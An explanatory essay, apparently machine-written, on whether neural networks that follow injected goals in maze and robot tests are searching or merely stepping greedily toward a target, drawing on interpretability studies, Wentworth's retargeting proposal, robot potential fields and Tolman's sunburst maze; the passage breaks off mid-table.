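# How greedy goal-following can pass goal-injection tests without search

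## What a goal-injection test is and what it is meant to show

In a goal-injection test, researchers change a trained neural network's internals so that it treats something new as its target, then check whether its behaviour suits the new target. Mazes and grid worlds are convenient for this because it is easy to see where an agent is heading, and a short program can work out the best route for comparison.

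An edited agent that takes a sensible new route may have found it by considering possible futures, but an agent that only steps toward whatever is marked as the target will also take a new route once the mark moves. The test is informative only to the extent that these two explanations predict different behaviour, and in many layouts their predictions barely differ.

### The network and the edit

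A policy network takes an observation and outputs a probability for each action the agent can take. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one that steers a mouse through mazes containing a piece of cheese. It takes a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the maze and outputs five probabilities, one for each direction and one for staying put.

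Between its input and output, the network computes intermediate numbers called activations. In a simple network, each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by a table of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result and sets anything negative to zero. Training fixes the weights and biases, but the network recomputes the activations for every observation. In networks built for images, the activations form grids called channels, in which each position corresponds to a part of the image. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers in all. Eleven of those channels have their high values where the cheese is.

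A goal edit changes activations or weights so that the network treats something new as its target. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) defines an activation edit as inserting a function g at some layer, without changing any weights, so that the remaining layers receive g(h) instead of the activations h. The function can be very crude. In the maze network, setting a single activation in one channel to +5.5 was often enough to send the mouse to the matching part of the maze.

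Other choices of g add a fixed vector or swap in activations recorded on a different input. *Editing the Goal* (2026) uses both on π0.5, a robot policy that takes written instructions. It edits the internal state of the goal word without changing the instruction's text, and the edit must be reapplied at every call to the policy. In the additive version, the vector is the goal word's state under the wanted instruction minus its state under the original one, averaged over 256 demonstration frames.

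A weight edit, by contrast, persists. *Behavior Uncloning* (2026) trains a classifier on the policy's features to identify which of several modes of behaviour the policy is in. It then freezes the classifier and uses its gradients to adjust the policy's weights toward the wanted mode.

### Running the test

The experimenter must first find the activations that track the target. In the maze network, this meant putting the cheese in different places and looking for channels whose high values moved with it. In other work, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from the activations. Both methods find correlations, so their results need checking before anyone builds on them. Mini and colleagues did this by replacing the eleven channels' activations with values from other mazes. If those channels affect the mouse only by encoding the cheese's location,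 values from a maze with the cheese in the same spot should leave its behaviour unchanged, and values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect it.

The next step is to overwrite the goal. It helps to know that the agent responds to a real change of target, because an agent that ignores a real new goal is unlikely to follow an injected one. For one set of tasks, in which a robot must pick up the correct one of two black bowls, *Editing the Goal* used only four scenes where rewriting the instruction redirected the robot in five runs out of five.

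The agent then runs with the edit in place, and the experimenter compares its new route with the one it took before. To pass, the new route must suit the new target. A change of route is not enough, because the route can change while the target stays the same. In the grid world of *Policy Gradient Steering*, for example, the goal square stays put and the edits aim only to move the policy from one of two routes to the other. For the maze network, Mini and colleagues scored the fit between route and target by taking the direct path to the injected location and computing the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to each step. The geometric mean keeps a long path from scoring badly just because it is long.

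### Search and greedy goal-following

Search means working out the consequences of several possible actions at the moment of decision and choosing by comparing them. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the source of much of this discussion, adds that the system must explicitly represent the objective by which it scores the options. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) find that familiar search algorithms all generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the evaluations to narrow the field. There is no settled definition, a problem raised in *searching for searching for search*. According to *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, current networks probably use heuristics that approximate parts of an optimisation procedure without cleanly carrying one out.

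A toy agent makes the idea concrete. *notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents*, an informal post that opens with a warning about its own quality, describes an imaginary maze-solver whose target is a yellow star. For every sequence of moves up to some maximum length, the agent simulates where the mouse would end up. It scores each outcome and carries out the best sequence. The score is

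V = −(|mouse x − star x| + |mouse y − star y|),

that is, minus the number of squares across and up that separate mouse from star, with walls ignored. The simulation is where the expense lies: with four moves to choose from, there are over a million sequences of ten steps.

Now keep the score and throw away the simulation. An agent that looks only at the squares next to the mouse, and moves to the one with the highest V, is following its goal greedily: it takes whichever available step most reduces some measure of distance to the target, and considers nothing after that step. (Ranking four neighbouring squares is a comparison too, strictly speaking. The line that matters is whether anything beyond the next step enters into it.)

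In an open room, the two agents are indistinguishable. Both walk to the star by a shortest path, and if someone overwrites the star's coordinates, both turn and walk to the new place. If a long wall stands between the mouse and the star, the planner gets around it, provided the maximum sequence length allows, because some sequence ends on the star and earns the highest possible score, zero. The greedy agent walks up to the wall and stays there.

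The difference between a system that searches and a greedy one matters most in situations unlike those of its training. A system that searches can be expected to pursue a new goal competently there, at least where its model of the world is still accurate. A greedy system can be expected to do so only where the next step toward the target is also the right step. Some proposals in AI safety depend on which of the two a network is. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* suggests finding an AI's internal search process and setting its input to a target that the developers have chosen, which assumes that the AI has such a process. *searching for searching for search* notes that it would also be useful to show conclusively that a network does not search, since this would imply a limited ability to generalise and might make deception less likely.

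A system can readily accept new targets without using search. A remark in the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* describes estimating distances in a maze by ignoring the walls and measuring the straight line between two squares. This measure depends on the kind of environment and not on any particular goal, so a greedy rule built on it will accept any target it is given.

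### How much a new route is worth

The standard way to weigh such evidence is with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed result if the network searches divided by its probability if the network follows its goal greedily. Multiplying the odds of search before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds, even if the result looks impressive on video.

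The numbers in the following table are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Layout | Probability of the right new route if the network searches | The same if it is greedy | Ratio if the agent takes the route | Ratio if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| One where a greedy agent should fail | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.05 |

Someone who starts at even odds that the network searches should put the probability at about 51% after a success in the open layout, and at 95% after a success in the hard one. It would take about 55 open-layout successes in a row to match a single success in the hard layout, even if every run counted as independent evidence, which is a generous assumption when the same network produces them all. This is why researchers build layouts with detours and traps, where stepping toward the target is the wrong move.

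In practice, edits often have no effect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced activations in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model navigating grids written as text. The model's action probabilities changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the action. Editing a single layer at the positions that mark the chat format had no effect.

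Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an edit works only half the time for either kind of network, and that the agent otherwise carries on as before. In the hard layout, the chance of taking the right new route falls to 0.475 for a searching network and 0.025 for a greedy one. The ratio is still 19, so a success is as strong evidence of search as before. The chances of failure are now 0.525 and 0.975, a ratio of about 0.54, compared with 0.05 when the edit always works. Failure therefore loses nearly all its strength as evidence against search, and when an agent does not reach its injected target in a hard layout, this may be better evidence that the edit failed than that the agent is greedy.

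A ratio also compares only the two explanations it includes. NicholasKees and janus warn that a positive result can come from something fundamentally different from the hypothesis under test. The obvious candidate here is a network whose learned measure of distance already accounts for the walls. Such a network could walk round the wall one greedy step at a time, and the 19 in the table would be no evidence against it.

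### A goal, or a belief about where the target is?

The phrase "goal edit" covers two different things. Suppose the cheese is at the bottom right, but after an edit the mouse heads for the top left. The edit may have made the top left the mouse's goal, or it may have left cheese as the goal and changed where the network represents the cheese as being.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) insists that AI systems generally can represent something without having it as a goal. A system can represent that an earthquake has happened without having an earthquake as its goal, though the content is the same. He cites an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. Its travel advice had changed, but Chalmers counts this as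 an edit to the model's beliefs, and it would be odd to say that the model had acquired a new goal.

We often can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system's goal or its beliefs have changed. Chalmers discusses a principle on which a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in a way that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. The mouse's walk to the top left fits this whether we credit it with a desire for that corner or with a desire for cheese and a false belief about where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues call the eleven channels representations of a goal. Yet they write that, after they swap activations, "the network behaves as if the cheese were at that location", which describes a changed belief at least as well as a changed goal.

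The two edits change different parts of the toy maze-solver in *notes on internal objectives in toy models of agents*. Overwriting the star's coordinates in the world model is a belief edit. Rewiring the scoring function to measure distance to a red gem in the maze is a goal edit, and it leaves the agent's picture of the maze intact. If the injected location happens to be where the gem is, both edits produce the same path. Moving the gem distinguishes them, because the agent follows the gem after the goal edit but still goes to the old spot after the belief edit.

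Mistaken beliefs can also make an agent look worse at pursuing its goal than it is. Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct the map of the grid encoded in GPT-OSS-20B's activations, then compared the model's moves with the best moves on that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. An experimenter who scored moves only against the real grid would have attributed all of those errors to poor pursuit of the goal.

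Whether the edited activations hold a goal or a belief is a separate question from whether the mechanism that uses them searches. The toy maze-solver searches, and changing only a belief can redirect it. The same post's other toy agent is a thermostat made of two artificial neurons, whose biases set its target temperature. When the target is 20 degrees and the room is at 22, the air conditioning comes on. If the biases are changed so that the target is 25, the radiator comes on instead. This is a clear case of editing a goal, and the new behaviour suits the new target, even though the thermostat doesn't compare possible futures.

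## The case that a successful redirect is evidence of search

The toy thermostat can act sensibly on a new target because its task is so simple. Crossing an unfamiliar maze to a square that has never been a target before is much harder. The case for reading a successful redirect as evidence of search is that the harder the task and the less familiar the new target, the fewer simple mechanisms could produce the right behaviour.

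### Retargeting the search

In 2022, alignment researcher John Wentworth based a safety proposal on the idea that a trained network's search could accept a new goal. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* addresses the inner alignment problem, which is that training may leave an AI pursuing a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. Wentworth assumes that the AI has a usable internal concept of the goal its developers want, such as doing what the user intends, and a general-purpose search process that takes a goal as input. With good enough tools for reading the network's internals, developers would find both, then point the search at the concept by rewiring the network or setting the search's input.

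A goal-injection test does this on a small scale. In the maze network, the channels that track the cheese correspond to the concept, and overwriting them corresponds to the rewiring. If the mouse then navigates competently to the new location, one could take that as evidence that both of Wentworth's assumptions hold for this network.

Wentworth says that either could fail. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's internal terms than "human values", and he doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. A 2024 post, *the pointer resolution problem*, raises the worry that concepts matching what people care about may exist inside a network but be very fuzzy. Maze experiments can't do much to settle that, because a location is an unusually crisp concept. They bear more directly on whether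 there is a search process to retarget. Wentworth adds that a system without one may be less dangerous, if dangerous intelligence requires retargetable search.

### Search that does not try everything

The toy planner described earlier simulates every possible sequence of moves. If all search worked like that, training would be unlikely to produce it, and a good new route would be weak evidence of search. Wentworth found that many people who were pessimistic about his proposal pictured search roughly this way. He calls it "babble and prune", which means generating whole candidate plans, throwing out the bad ones and repeating. His follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), argues that people rarely plan this way and that good search algorithms don't either.

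His example is a trip to the grocery store. There are a dozen shops around town, so location hardly restricts the plan and the planner can choose it later. The calendar is nearly full, so the planner looks for a free slot first, then picks a shop near whatever comes before or after it. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favours a slot at the end of the day. The planner never compares complete trips. Each constraint rules out a large share of the possible plans at once, and the planner can settle details such as the exact route later.

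Breaking a problem into subproblems saves work in a similar way. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle finds ways to points in between, such as Sacramento or Portland, and builds on those instead of listing complete routes. Getting to Sacramento is also a route-finding problem, so the same process can solve it with different endpoints. This gives Wentworth a reason to expect search to be retargetable, since a process that calls itself on subproblems must already accept different goals.

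An efficient search also needs heuristics, rules of thumb for where to look. Heuristics tend to be specialised, which seems to count against the claim that search is general. Wentworth replies that there are general methods for producing them. He describes one called relaxation, which ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains and uses its solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance mentioned earlier, and the search can try squares where that distance is short first. The same measure will guide a search between any two points.

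In the comments, Leon Lang asked whether this only moves the babbling elsewhere, since a computer that lists the open shops still has to go through a database. Wentworth answered that babbling is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work is breaking a big problem into small ones.

If he is right, search could be easy enough for a network to learn, and researchers have since reported learned lookahead in a chess-playing network. But search may be hard to recognise, because NicholasKees and janus suspect that search algorithms can be much more varied and flexible than the usual examples.

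### The argument from generality

Suppose a maze has 100 open squares. A network could reach one fixed target by storing the right move for each of the other 99. To reach any square from any other, it would have to store 9,900 moves, and a new maze would need a new list. The list would also have no entries for targets that never came up in training. So if an experimenter injects such a target and the agent goes to it competently, a list of trained responses can't explain this. The network must have some mechanism that takes a target as input and works for targets that weren't in training.

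A defender of the list might reply that the network blends its responses to familiar targets near the new one. This could work for a square halfway between two trained targets in an open room, but it works less well for goals with several parts. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives an example in which one rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and another wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging their two routes might send a rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. Combining the goals first and then working out a route gives a path that collects all three. An agent that handles an injected goal like this is probably doing more than averaging.

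Wentworth also gives reasons to think that training favours general mechanisms. He borrows an argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization* that training tends to find compact solutions, and that a procedure that works out responses as needed is more compact than an enormous table of them. Thane Ruthenis added in the comments that the environment also creates direct pressure toward generality where failure is fatal, because agents often meet situations too new for them to have memorised a response.

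Ivan Vendrov had earlier argued that gradient descent, the standard method of training networks, does not select for inner search. He wrote that Wentworth's post had moved him substantially toward expecting inner search, but he still rejected the argument from compactness. He thought training favours small weights rather than short descriptions. He reasoned that if training usually produced compact solutions, researchers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten to a hundred, but in practice they managed a factor of about two before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that he had unpublished mathematics hinting that small weights and short descriptions are nearly equivalent.

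That dispute affects how likely we should consider search before seeing any test results. It doesn't change the case against the list, because a list fails on new targets no matter how training produced it.

### From taking goals to searching

Ruling out a list shows that the network takes goals as input, but the argument then concludes that the network searches, which doesn't follow.

Wentworth's own definition makes the gap easy to miss. He defines general-purpose search as any process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. Evaluating consequences is how one checks that the process works, but the process need not evaluate them internally. Oliver Sourbut objected that this definition seems to cover too much. His example is fitting a line to data by least squares, which means finding the line with the smallest total squared error. Matrix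 inversion computes that line directly for any suitable set of data, without proposing lines or comparing them. Sourbut would reserve the word "search" for algorithms that weigh proposals. Another commenter, TurnTrout, suggested "general-purpose planning" as a better name, but Wentworth wanted readers to think of classic search algorithms.

Whether a successful redirect is evidence of search depends partly on how search is defined. On Wentworth's definition, a network that solved a wide enough range of problems would count as searching whatever went on inside it, and a single redirect is one success on one problem. If search means comparing the consequences of several courses of action, good behaviour is evidence of it only where other mechanisms would have failed. The greedy rule described earlier is one of these other mechanisms, and it needs only straight-line distance to accept any target.

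### Would a trained search accept a new goal?

A network might also search and still not pursue a new goal when given one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He thought it unlikely that the systems people care about would contain a retargetable search. To him, saying they would was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments, and he thought search was too inefficient for training to favor it. A model that can do 10^15 arithmetic operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is in generating those plans, and changing the goal used to rank them doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

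Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be treating all search as brute force, and pointed to A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest score, which is its length so far plus a heuristic estimate of the distance still to go. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, the first complete route to have the lowest score is a shortest one.

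Shah answered that he had meant to include A*, and that it supported his point. Retargeting A* would require changing the heuristic as well as the goal, he said, and A* heuristics are "incredibly specific to the setting and goal".

A network that searches could still fail the goal-injection test if an edit changes its goal but leaves a heuristic that measures distance to the old target. Suppose the agent is in the middle of a closed corridor, with the old target ten squares away at the right-hand end and the new target ten squares away at the left-hand end. With the old heuristic, A* examines every square on the right before it tries the left. It examines 21 squares, counting the start, instead of the 11 it would need with an updated heuristic. In a larger maze the extra search could be far greater, and a network that can do only so much computation per move might reach its limit before it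 found the new target.

Wentworth again appealed to relaxation, a general method that can generate a new heuristic for each goal, and added that some heuristics, such as straight-line distance, don't need changing. Shah then separated two designs. In the first, the whole AI is an A* search with the same goal throughout training, and Shah saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts specific to that goal. In the second, a larger system chooses subgoals and passes each one to a search subroutine. It was unclear to Shah how redirecting the subroutine would help, since another part of the system sets the subroutine's goal.

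Wentworth had something like the subroutine in mind, and proposed editing only the outermost call, which sets the overall goal. The search could still call itself on subproblems. Shah found this design plausible and saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail on it, but he expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to their training, with search in a minor role. He also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human's search, even with the ability to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought this was basically possible, since people already take on quite arbitrary jobs, though he expected the result to be very unlike a normal human.

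Another commenter made a similar objection using Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with heuristics specialised for winning. If its goal became having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, those heuristics would not help, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Someone replied that systems this specialised would not be the general AIs that matter most for safety. The first commenter answered that general systems have specialities too. Humans, for example, are much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go.

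If Shah is right about how closely training ties a search to its goal, that changes how strongly a successful redirect supports search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a searching network has only a 60% chance of following an injected goal, while a greedy one has a 90% chance in an open layout. Success in that layout would lower the probability of search from 50% to 40%. In a layout where the greedy network has a 5% chance, success would still favour search by 12 to 1.

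### Outcome devaluation

Animal psychologists use a test with much the same logic. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. It may press because it wants the food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. In an outcome devaluation experiment, the researcher makes the food unappealing while the rat is away from the lever, then lets the rat press again without giving it any food. The rat should press less if it was pressing to get the food, but if it was pressing out of habit, it should carry on, at least for a while.

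Devaluation tests whether an animal combines its goals with knowledge about the world to guide its actions flexibly. Abel and Ho, who trace the method to a 1985 paper by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, say this ability is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. In their example, an experimenter moves the water in a maze to a new place. If the rat stops going to the old place after minimal training, researchers take this as evidence that it represents a goal. The training must be minimal because a rat acting from habit would also stop after enough unrewarded trips. A goal edit with no retraining avoids this problem.

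Moving the water may only require the rat to update its belief about where the water is, whereas making the food unappealing changes how much the rat wants it. Either way, devaluation separates behaviour that depends on an outcome from behaviour that a situation triggers regardless of outcome, but it shows little about lookahead. To pass the lever test, an agent needs only a stored link from pressing to food and a current value for food, so that it stops pressing when the value falls. It doesn't need to work out later steps or compare routes. A successful redirect requires more, because the agent has to start doing something new and do it competently. But a rat that always steps toward where it believes the water is would also abandon the old place once it learned of the move, and in an open maze it would reach the new one.

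## The case that a greedy rule is enough

A rat that always steps toward where it believes the water is follows a very short rule. Let s be the agent's current state, g its target, and d(s, g) a measure of the distance between them. The agent moves to the open neighbour s′ with the smallest d(s′, g), and stays put if no neighbour is nearer the target than s. Overwriting g redirects the agent without any other change. The case against treating a redirect as evidence of search is that this rule can often produce the redirect on its own.

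### When the rule succeeds

The agent reaches its target if every state it visits on the way has an open neighbour nearer the target. The condition covers only the states the agent visits, so the rest of the maze can be full of dead ends. Each step brings the agent closer to the target, so it never revisits a square, and on a finite grid it must either arrive or stop short.

Suppose an agent is at (1,1) on a 5×5 grid, where squares are named by column and row, counting from the bottom left. The distance d between two squares is the number of columns plus the number of rows between them. The agent's target is (5,1), four steps to the right. An edit then changes the target to (3,5), so d = 2 + 4 = 6. Moving up or right would reduce d equally, so the rule needs a way to break ties. If it breaks ties by moving up, the agent goes up to (1,5) and then right to the target, taking six steps in total.

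No planner could do better, because a single step can reduce d by at most one. With this measure, whenever the greedy agent reaches the goal, it has taken a shortest route, so comparing its route length with the best possible one can't distinguish it from a planner. The greedy agent does less computation, though. It evaluates at most 24 distances, four at each step, whereas a planner that simulates every sequence of six moves has to go through 4,096 sequences.

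With a wall added at (1,3), the agent goes up to (1,2), finds the way up blocked, steps right and continues up the second column. It still arrives in six steps. The wall didn't affect its choices until the agent was next to it, and a step right had been as good as a step up all along, though to an observer the agent seems to have steered round the obstacle. Of the 15 six-step routes in the open grid, nine avoid (1,3), and here the agent will find one of those nine however it breaks ties.

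A greedy agent does not always reach the target. If the wall is at (3,4) instead, just below the target, an agent that prefers to move up still arrives, but one that prefers to move right goes along the bottom row to (3,1), climbs to (3,3) and gets stuck two squares below the target. Whether the agent passes depends on its preferred direction, which is an arbitrary detail of the rule.

### The cup

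In the next layout, the greedy rule fails however it breaks ties. The target is at (5,3), the agent starts at (1,3), and walls at (3,2), (3,4), (4,2), (4,3) and (4,4) form a cup that opens toward the agent. The table shows the distance from each open square to the target.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 5 | 4 | wall | wall | 1 |
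| Row 3 | 4 (start) | 3 | 2 | wall | 0 (target) |
| Row 2 | 5 | 4 | wall | wall | 1 |
| Row 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The agent moves right to (3,3), where the distance is 2. The only open neighbouring square is the one it just left, where the distance is 3, so the agent stays at (3,3). This is a local minimum, a state other than the target from which every available step leads farther away. Without the instruction to stay put, the agent would move back and forth between (3,3) and (2,3) forever.

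The agent can reach the goal from the start in eight steps, along either the bottom row or the top row. But to get out of the cup, it must let its distance to the goal rise from 2 to 5 before that distance can fall again, which the greedy rule does not allow.

A real policy network outputs probabilities, so an agent that samples its actions will sometimes step the wrong way. If each wrong step has a 10% chance, the chance of going from (3,3) straight over the edge of the cup, on one side or the other, is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 in 500. Escape is therefore unlikely in a run of a few dozen moves but quite likely in a run of several thousand, where the agent could pass without any lookahead.

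### How a network could carry out the rule

The rule takes only a few simple operations to implement. Suppose one channel has a 1 at the target's square and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying each activation by its column number and adding up the results gives the target's column. A second channel that marks the mouse gives the mouse's column in the same way, and the target's column minus the mouse's can serve as the score for moving right. The score for moving left is minus that number, and the scores for up and down are calculated similarly from rows. The network then subtracts a large penalty from the score for any direction with a wall right next to the mouse. Staying put scores zero and is chosen if there is a tie.

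This small network moves along the longer axis first but otherwise behaves like the greedy agent. In the cup, it stops at (3,3). It needs only the weighted sums and cut-offs at zero that ordinary layers provide. Moving the 1 to another square redirects it completely. The injected activation works as a beacon, the term in animal navigation research for a conspicuous cue that an animal simply approaches. The experimenter reapplies the edit at every step, so the beacon remains in place while the mouse moves.

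That is only a sketch, but it fits some of what researchers know about the maze network. The channels that track the cheese are midway through the network, which leaves plenty of later layers to turn a marked location into a preference for certain steps. In an informal write-up of their work, Mini and colleagues described the edited network as "attracted to a target location nearby", which sounds more like moving greedily toward a target than planning a route to it.

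During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and the network learned to head for that corner as well as for cheese. In most mazes, the routes to the corner and the cheese split at some square. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs with such a square and tested which features of the maze predicted whether the mouse would go for the cheese. The straight-line distance from that square to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps along the corridors. An optimal agent would generally choose based only on the number of steps. They concluded that seeing cheese nearby triggers the network's pursuit of it.

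Two things limit how far this supports the greedy view. First, it concerns which target the mouse goes for, and a mouse could choose its target by straight-line distance and then plan the route. Second, the number of steps also matters, and the evidence for its influence is stronger. Mini and colleagues ran the same analysis on 13 networks that differed in where the cheese was during training. More steps made the cheese less attractive in all 13, while greater straight-line distance did so in nine. They were confident that the number of steps affects the network's decisions and more cautious about straight-line distance.

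### Potential fields in robotics

Roboticists built machines on this principle decades ago. They had usually left collision avoidance to a high-level planner, which worked out a safe path for low-level control to follow. Planning was far slower than the robot's responses, so robots had trouble coping with a changing scene. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, moved much of the job into the fast low-level control. His robot moves through an imaginary field of forces in which the goal attracts it and obstacles repel it.

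In its basic form, the field gives every position x a potential

U(x) = ½k|x − g|² + ½η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)²,

where g is the goal, ρ is the distance to the nearest point of the obstacle, and k and η set the strengths of the pull and the push. The second term applies only within a distance ρ₀ of the obstacle. The force on the robot points in the direction in which U falls fastest, so the robot in effect rolls downhill. This is a continuous version of the greedy rule, with one difference: obstacles push the robot away before it touches them, whereas a wall in the grid only closes off a step.

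Khatib demonstrated the method on a PUMA 560 robot arm, which used a vision system to avoid moving obstacles. The controller updated its commands 225 times a second. Changing g in such a system redirects the arm at once, and there is no old plan to revise. An observer who saw the arm swing toward a new goal and curve around a moving object might well think it had planned ahead.

Khatib thought the most promising arrangement was to have a high-level planner set intermediate goals and a potential field take the robot to each one. He noted that local minima can occur in cluttered surroundings and bring the robot to a stable stop before its goal. Local procedures could get it out of some of them, but he expected the method to remain limited on complex tasks because it has only "a local perspective of the robot environment". Exploring the field to link its minima would give a complete path, but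 it would take too much computation for real-time control.

Five years later, Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, described using a similar method on CARMEL, a 125-kilogram wheeled robot. They called local minima perhaps the best-known problem with potential fields, and gave the example of a robot running into a U-shaped obstacle, like the cup in the grid above. They also found that two door posts could push the robot away from the gap between them, and that the robot tended to oscillate near obstacles and in narrow corridors. The greedy agent on the grid doesn't have these other problems because its walls don't repel it.

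Koren and Borenstein first considered rules of thumb for escaping traps, but these tended to produce poor paths. They then switched to a system that monitored the robot's progress and called a global path planner when it detected a trap. They eventually abandoned potential fields altogether, citing in particular the oscillations, which they said tend not to show up in simulations or on slow robots.

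A robot with the intermediate system would follow a new target greedily and plan only when it got stuck, so a test in an open room would never trigger its planner. A robot can also avoid local minima without planning at each step. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* describes one method, which builds the field for a known environment from functions that have no local minima, so the distances already account for the walls.

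### The sunburst maze

A famous experiment on rats had the same ambiguity. In the 1940s, psychologists disagreed about whether a rat in a maze learns a series of responses or learns where the food is. *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish, 1946) tested what rats would do when their usual route was closed and one of the alternatives pointed straight at the food.

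The researchers trained 56 female rats to cross a round table three feet wide, enter an alley on the far side and follow a path that turned left, then right, then right again before a long final stretch to the food. Each rat made the trip five times. For the test, they blocked the alley, removed the food and the rest of the old path, and added new paths radiating from the table at ten-degree intervals. Twelve of these were six feet long. Six more, on the left, were only two feet long because the room was too small, and the researchers didn't count them as choices.

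Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Nineteen of the other 53 (36%) ran to the end of path 6, four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. If the rats had chosen at random among the twelve long paths, four or five would have taken each one. Only 9% took the two paths closest to the blocked alley, where a rat repeating its old response might have gone. Tolman and colleagues concluded that the rats had learned the location of the food and not just a sequence of turns.

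But the only light in the room was a 5-watt lamp six inches behind the food box, and it stayed there during the test, so the rats might simply have learned to run toward it. Tolman and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argued that the rats had faced the light head-on during training but would see it at an angle of 50 degrees from path 6. If the light could still draw them at that angle, it should also have drawn them to paths 5 and 7, where the angles were 40 and 60 degrees, but only five rats in total chose those paths. They thought the rats used the light as a landmark to locate where the food had been.

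That reply is effective against the idea that a familiar view of the light triggered running, but much less so against a greedy rule. A rat that compares the paths and takes the one ending nearest the light has no reason to spread its choices over the neighbouring paths, so the rule would predict a sharp preference for one path.

Later experiments make the result itself doubtful. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 13 studies containing 47 experiments, including the original. Subjects chose the shortcut more often than chance in 17% of the experiments. They favoured a path next to the blocked one in 32% and showed no preference in 26%. The light doesn't explain much of this either, because subjects approached or avoided visual cues in only 6%. No single feature of the original design accounts for its unusual result, though its scoring may have contributed.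 Rats could explore for minutes before choosing a path, and when a rat first ran down one of the short paths, the researchers counted its next choice instead.

Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, tested the effect of the light with 60 people in virtual reality. People tended to choose paths toward the goal when the light was behind it throughout, and paths close to the blocked one when there was no light. A third group trained with the light behind the goal, then took the test with the light on the other side of the maze. If the light were purely a beacon, it should have drawn them there, but their choices again centred on the blocked path. The light evidently helped people find the goal, though they didn't simply walk toward it. Moving the light is similar to editing a goal, and it separates the two accounts better than leaving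 the light in place.

Even if every rat had taken path 6 in a room with no lamp, the experiment would not have shown that rats search. Tolman and colleagues defined an expectation of food at a place as a disposition to take the path that points directly to that place. An agent that stores its target's location and always heads straight for it has that disposition, and so does the greedy agent on the grid. The sunburst maze was built to distinguish a remembered place from a remembered series of turns.

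### What the greedy view has to concede

The greedy account is easy to test because it predicts failure at every local minimum. On a grid, an experimenter can often tell where a greedy agent must fail without knowing anything about the network. Each step reduces the number of columns and rows between the agent and the goal by at most one, and a greedy agent that reaches the goal has never let that number rise. A greedy agent therefore fails whenever the shortest open route has more steps than that number. In the cup, it fails because the number is four and the shortest route takes eight steps.

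The prediction is the same whether the agent measures distance by counting squares or in a straight line. A step along a row or column reduces one of these distances exactly when it reduces the other, so both measures produce the same local minima.

If an edited agent gets through such a layout reliably and without long random wandering, it isn't following the plain greedy rule. Anyone who still doubts that the agent searches has to add something to the rule, such as a habit of following walls or a measure of distance that accounts for them. Each addition gives up some of the simplicity that made the greedy account attractive and implies new predictions.

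Even before any edit, the maze network's behaviour gives some reason to doubt that the plain rule is enough. According to Mini and colleagues, exactly one route joins any two squares in its mazes, and a greedy agent gets stuck wherever that route doubles back. In the mazes where it had to choose between cheese and corner, the network still reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, though that figure doesn't show how many of the routes doubled back. The number of steps to the cheese also affects whether the mouse goes for it. An agent that checks only the neighbouring squares and the straight-line distance can't calculate that number, so some part of the network must be responding to walls farther away.

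## A third view: stored distances and spreading signals

The greedy rule doesn't specify how the agent measures distance. The measure used so far ignores walls, but a greedy agent can also use one that accounts for them.

### The cup with true path lengths

The greedy agent stalls at (3,3) in the cup layout, where the walls form a pocket between the agent and its target. The next table shows the same layout, but each number is now the length of the shortest open route to the target.

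| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 7 | 6 | wall | wall | 1 |
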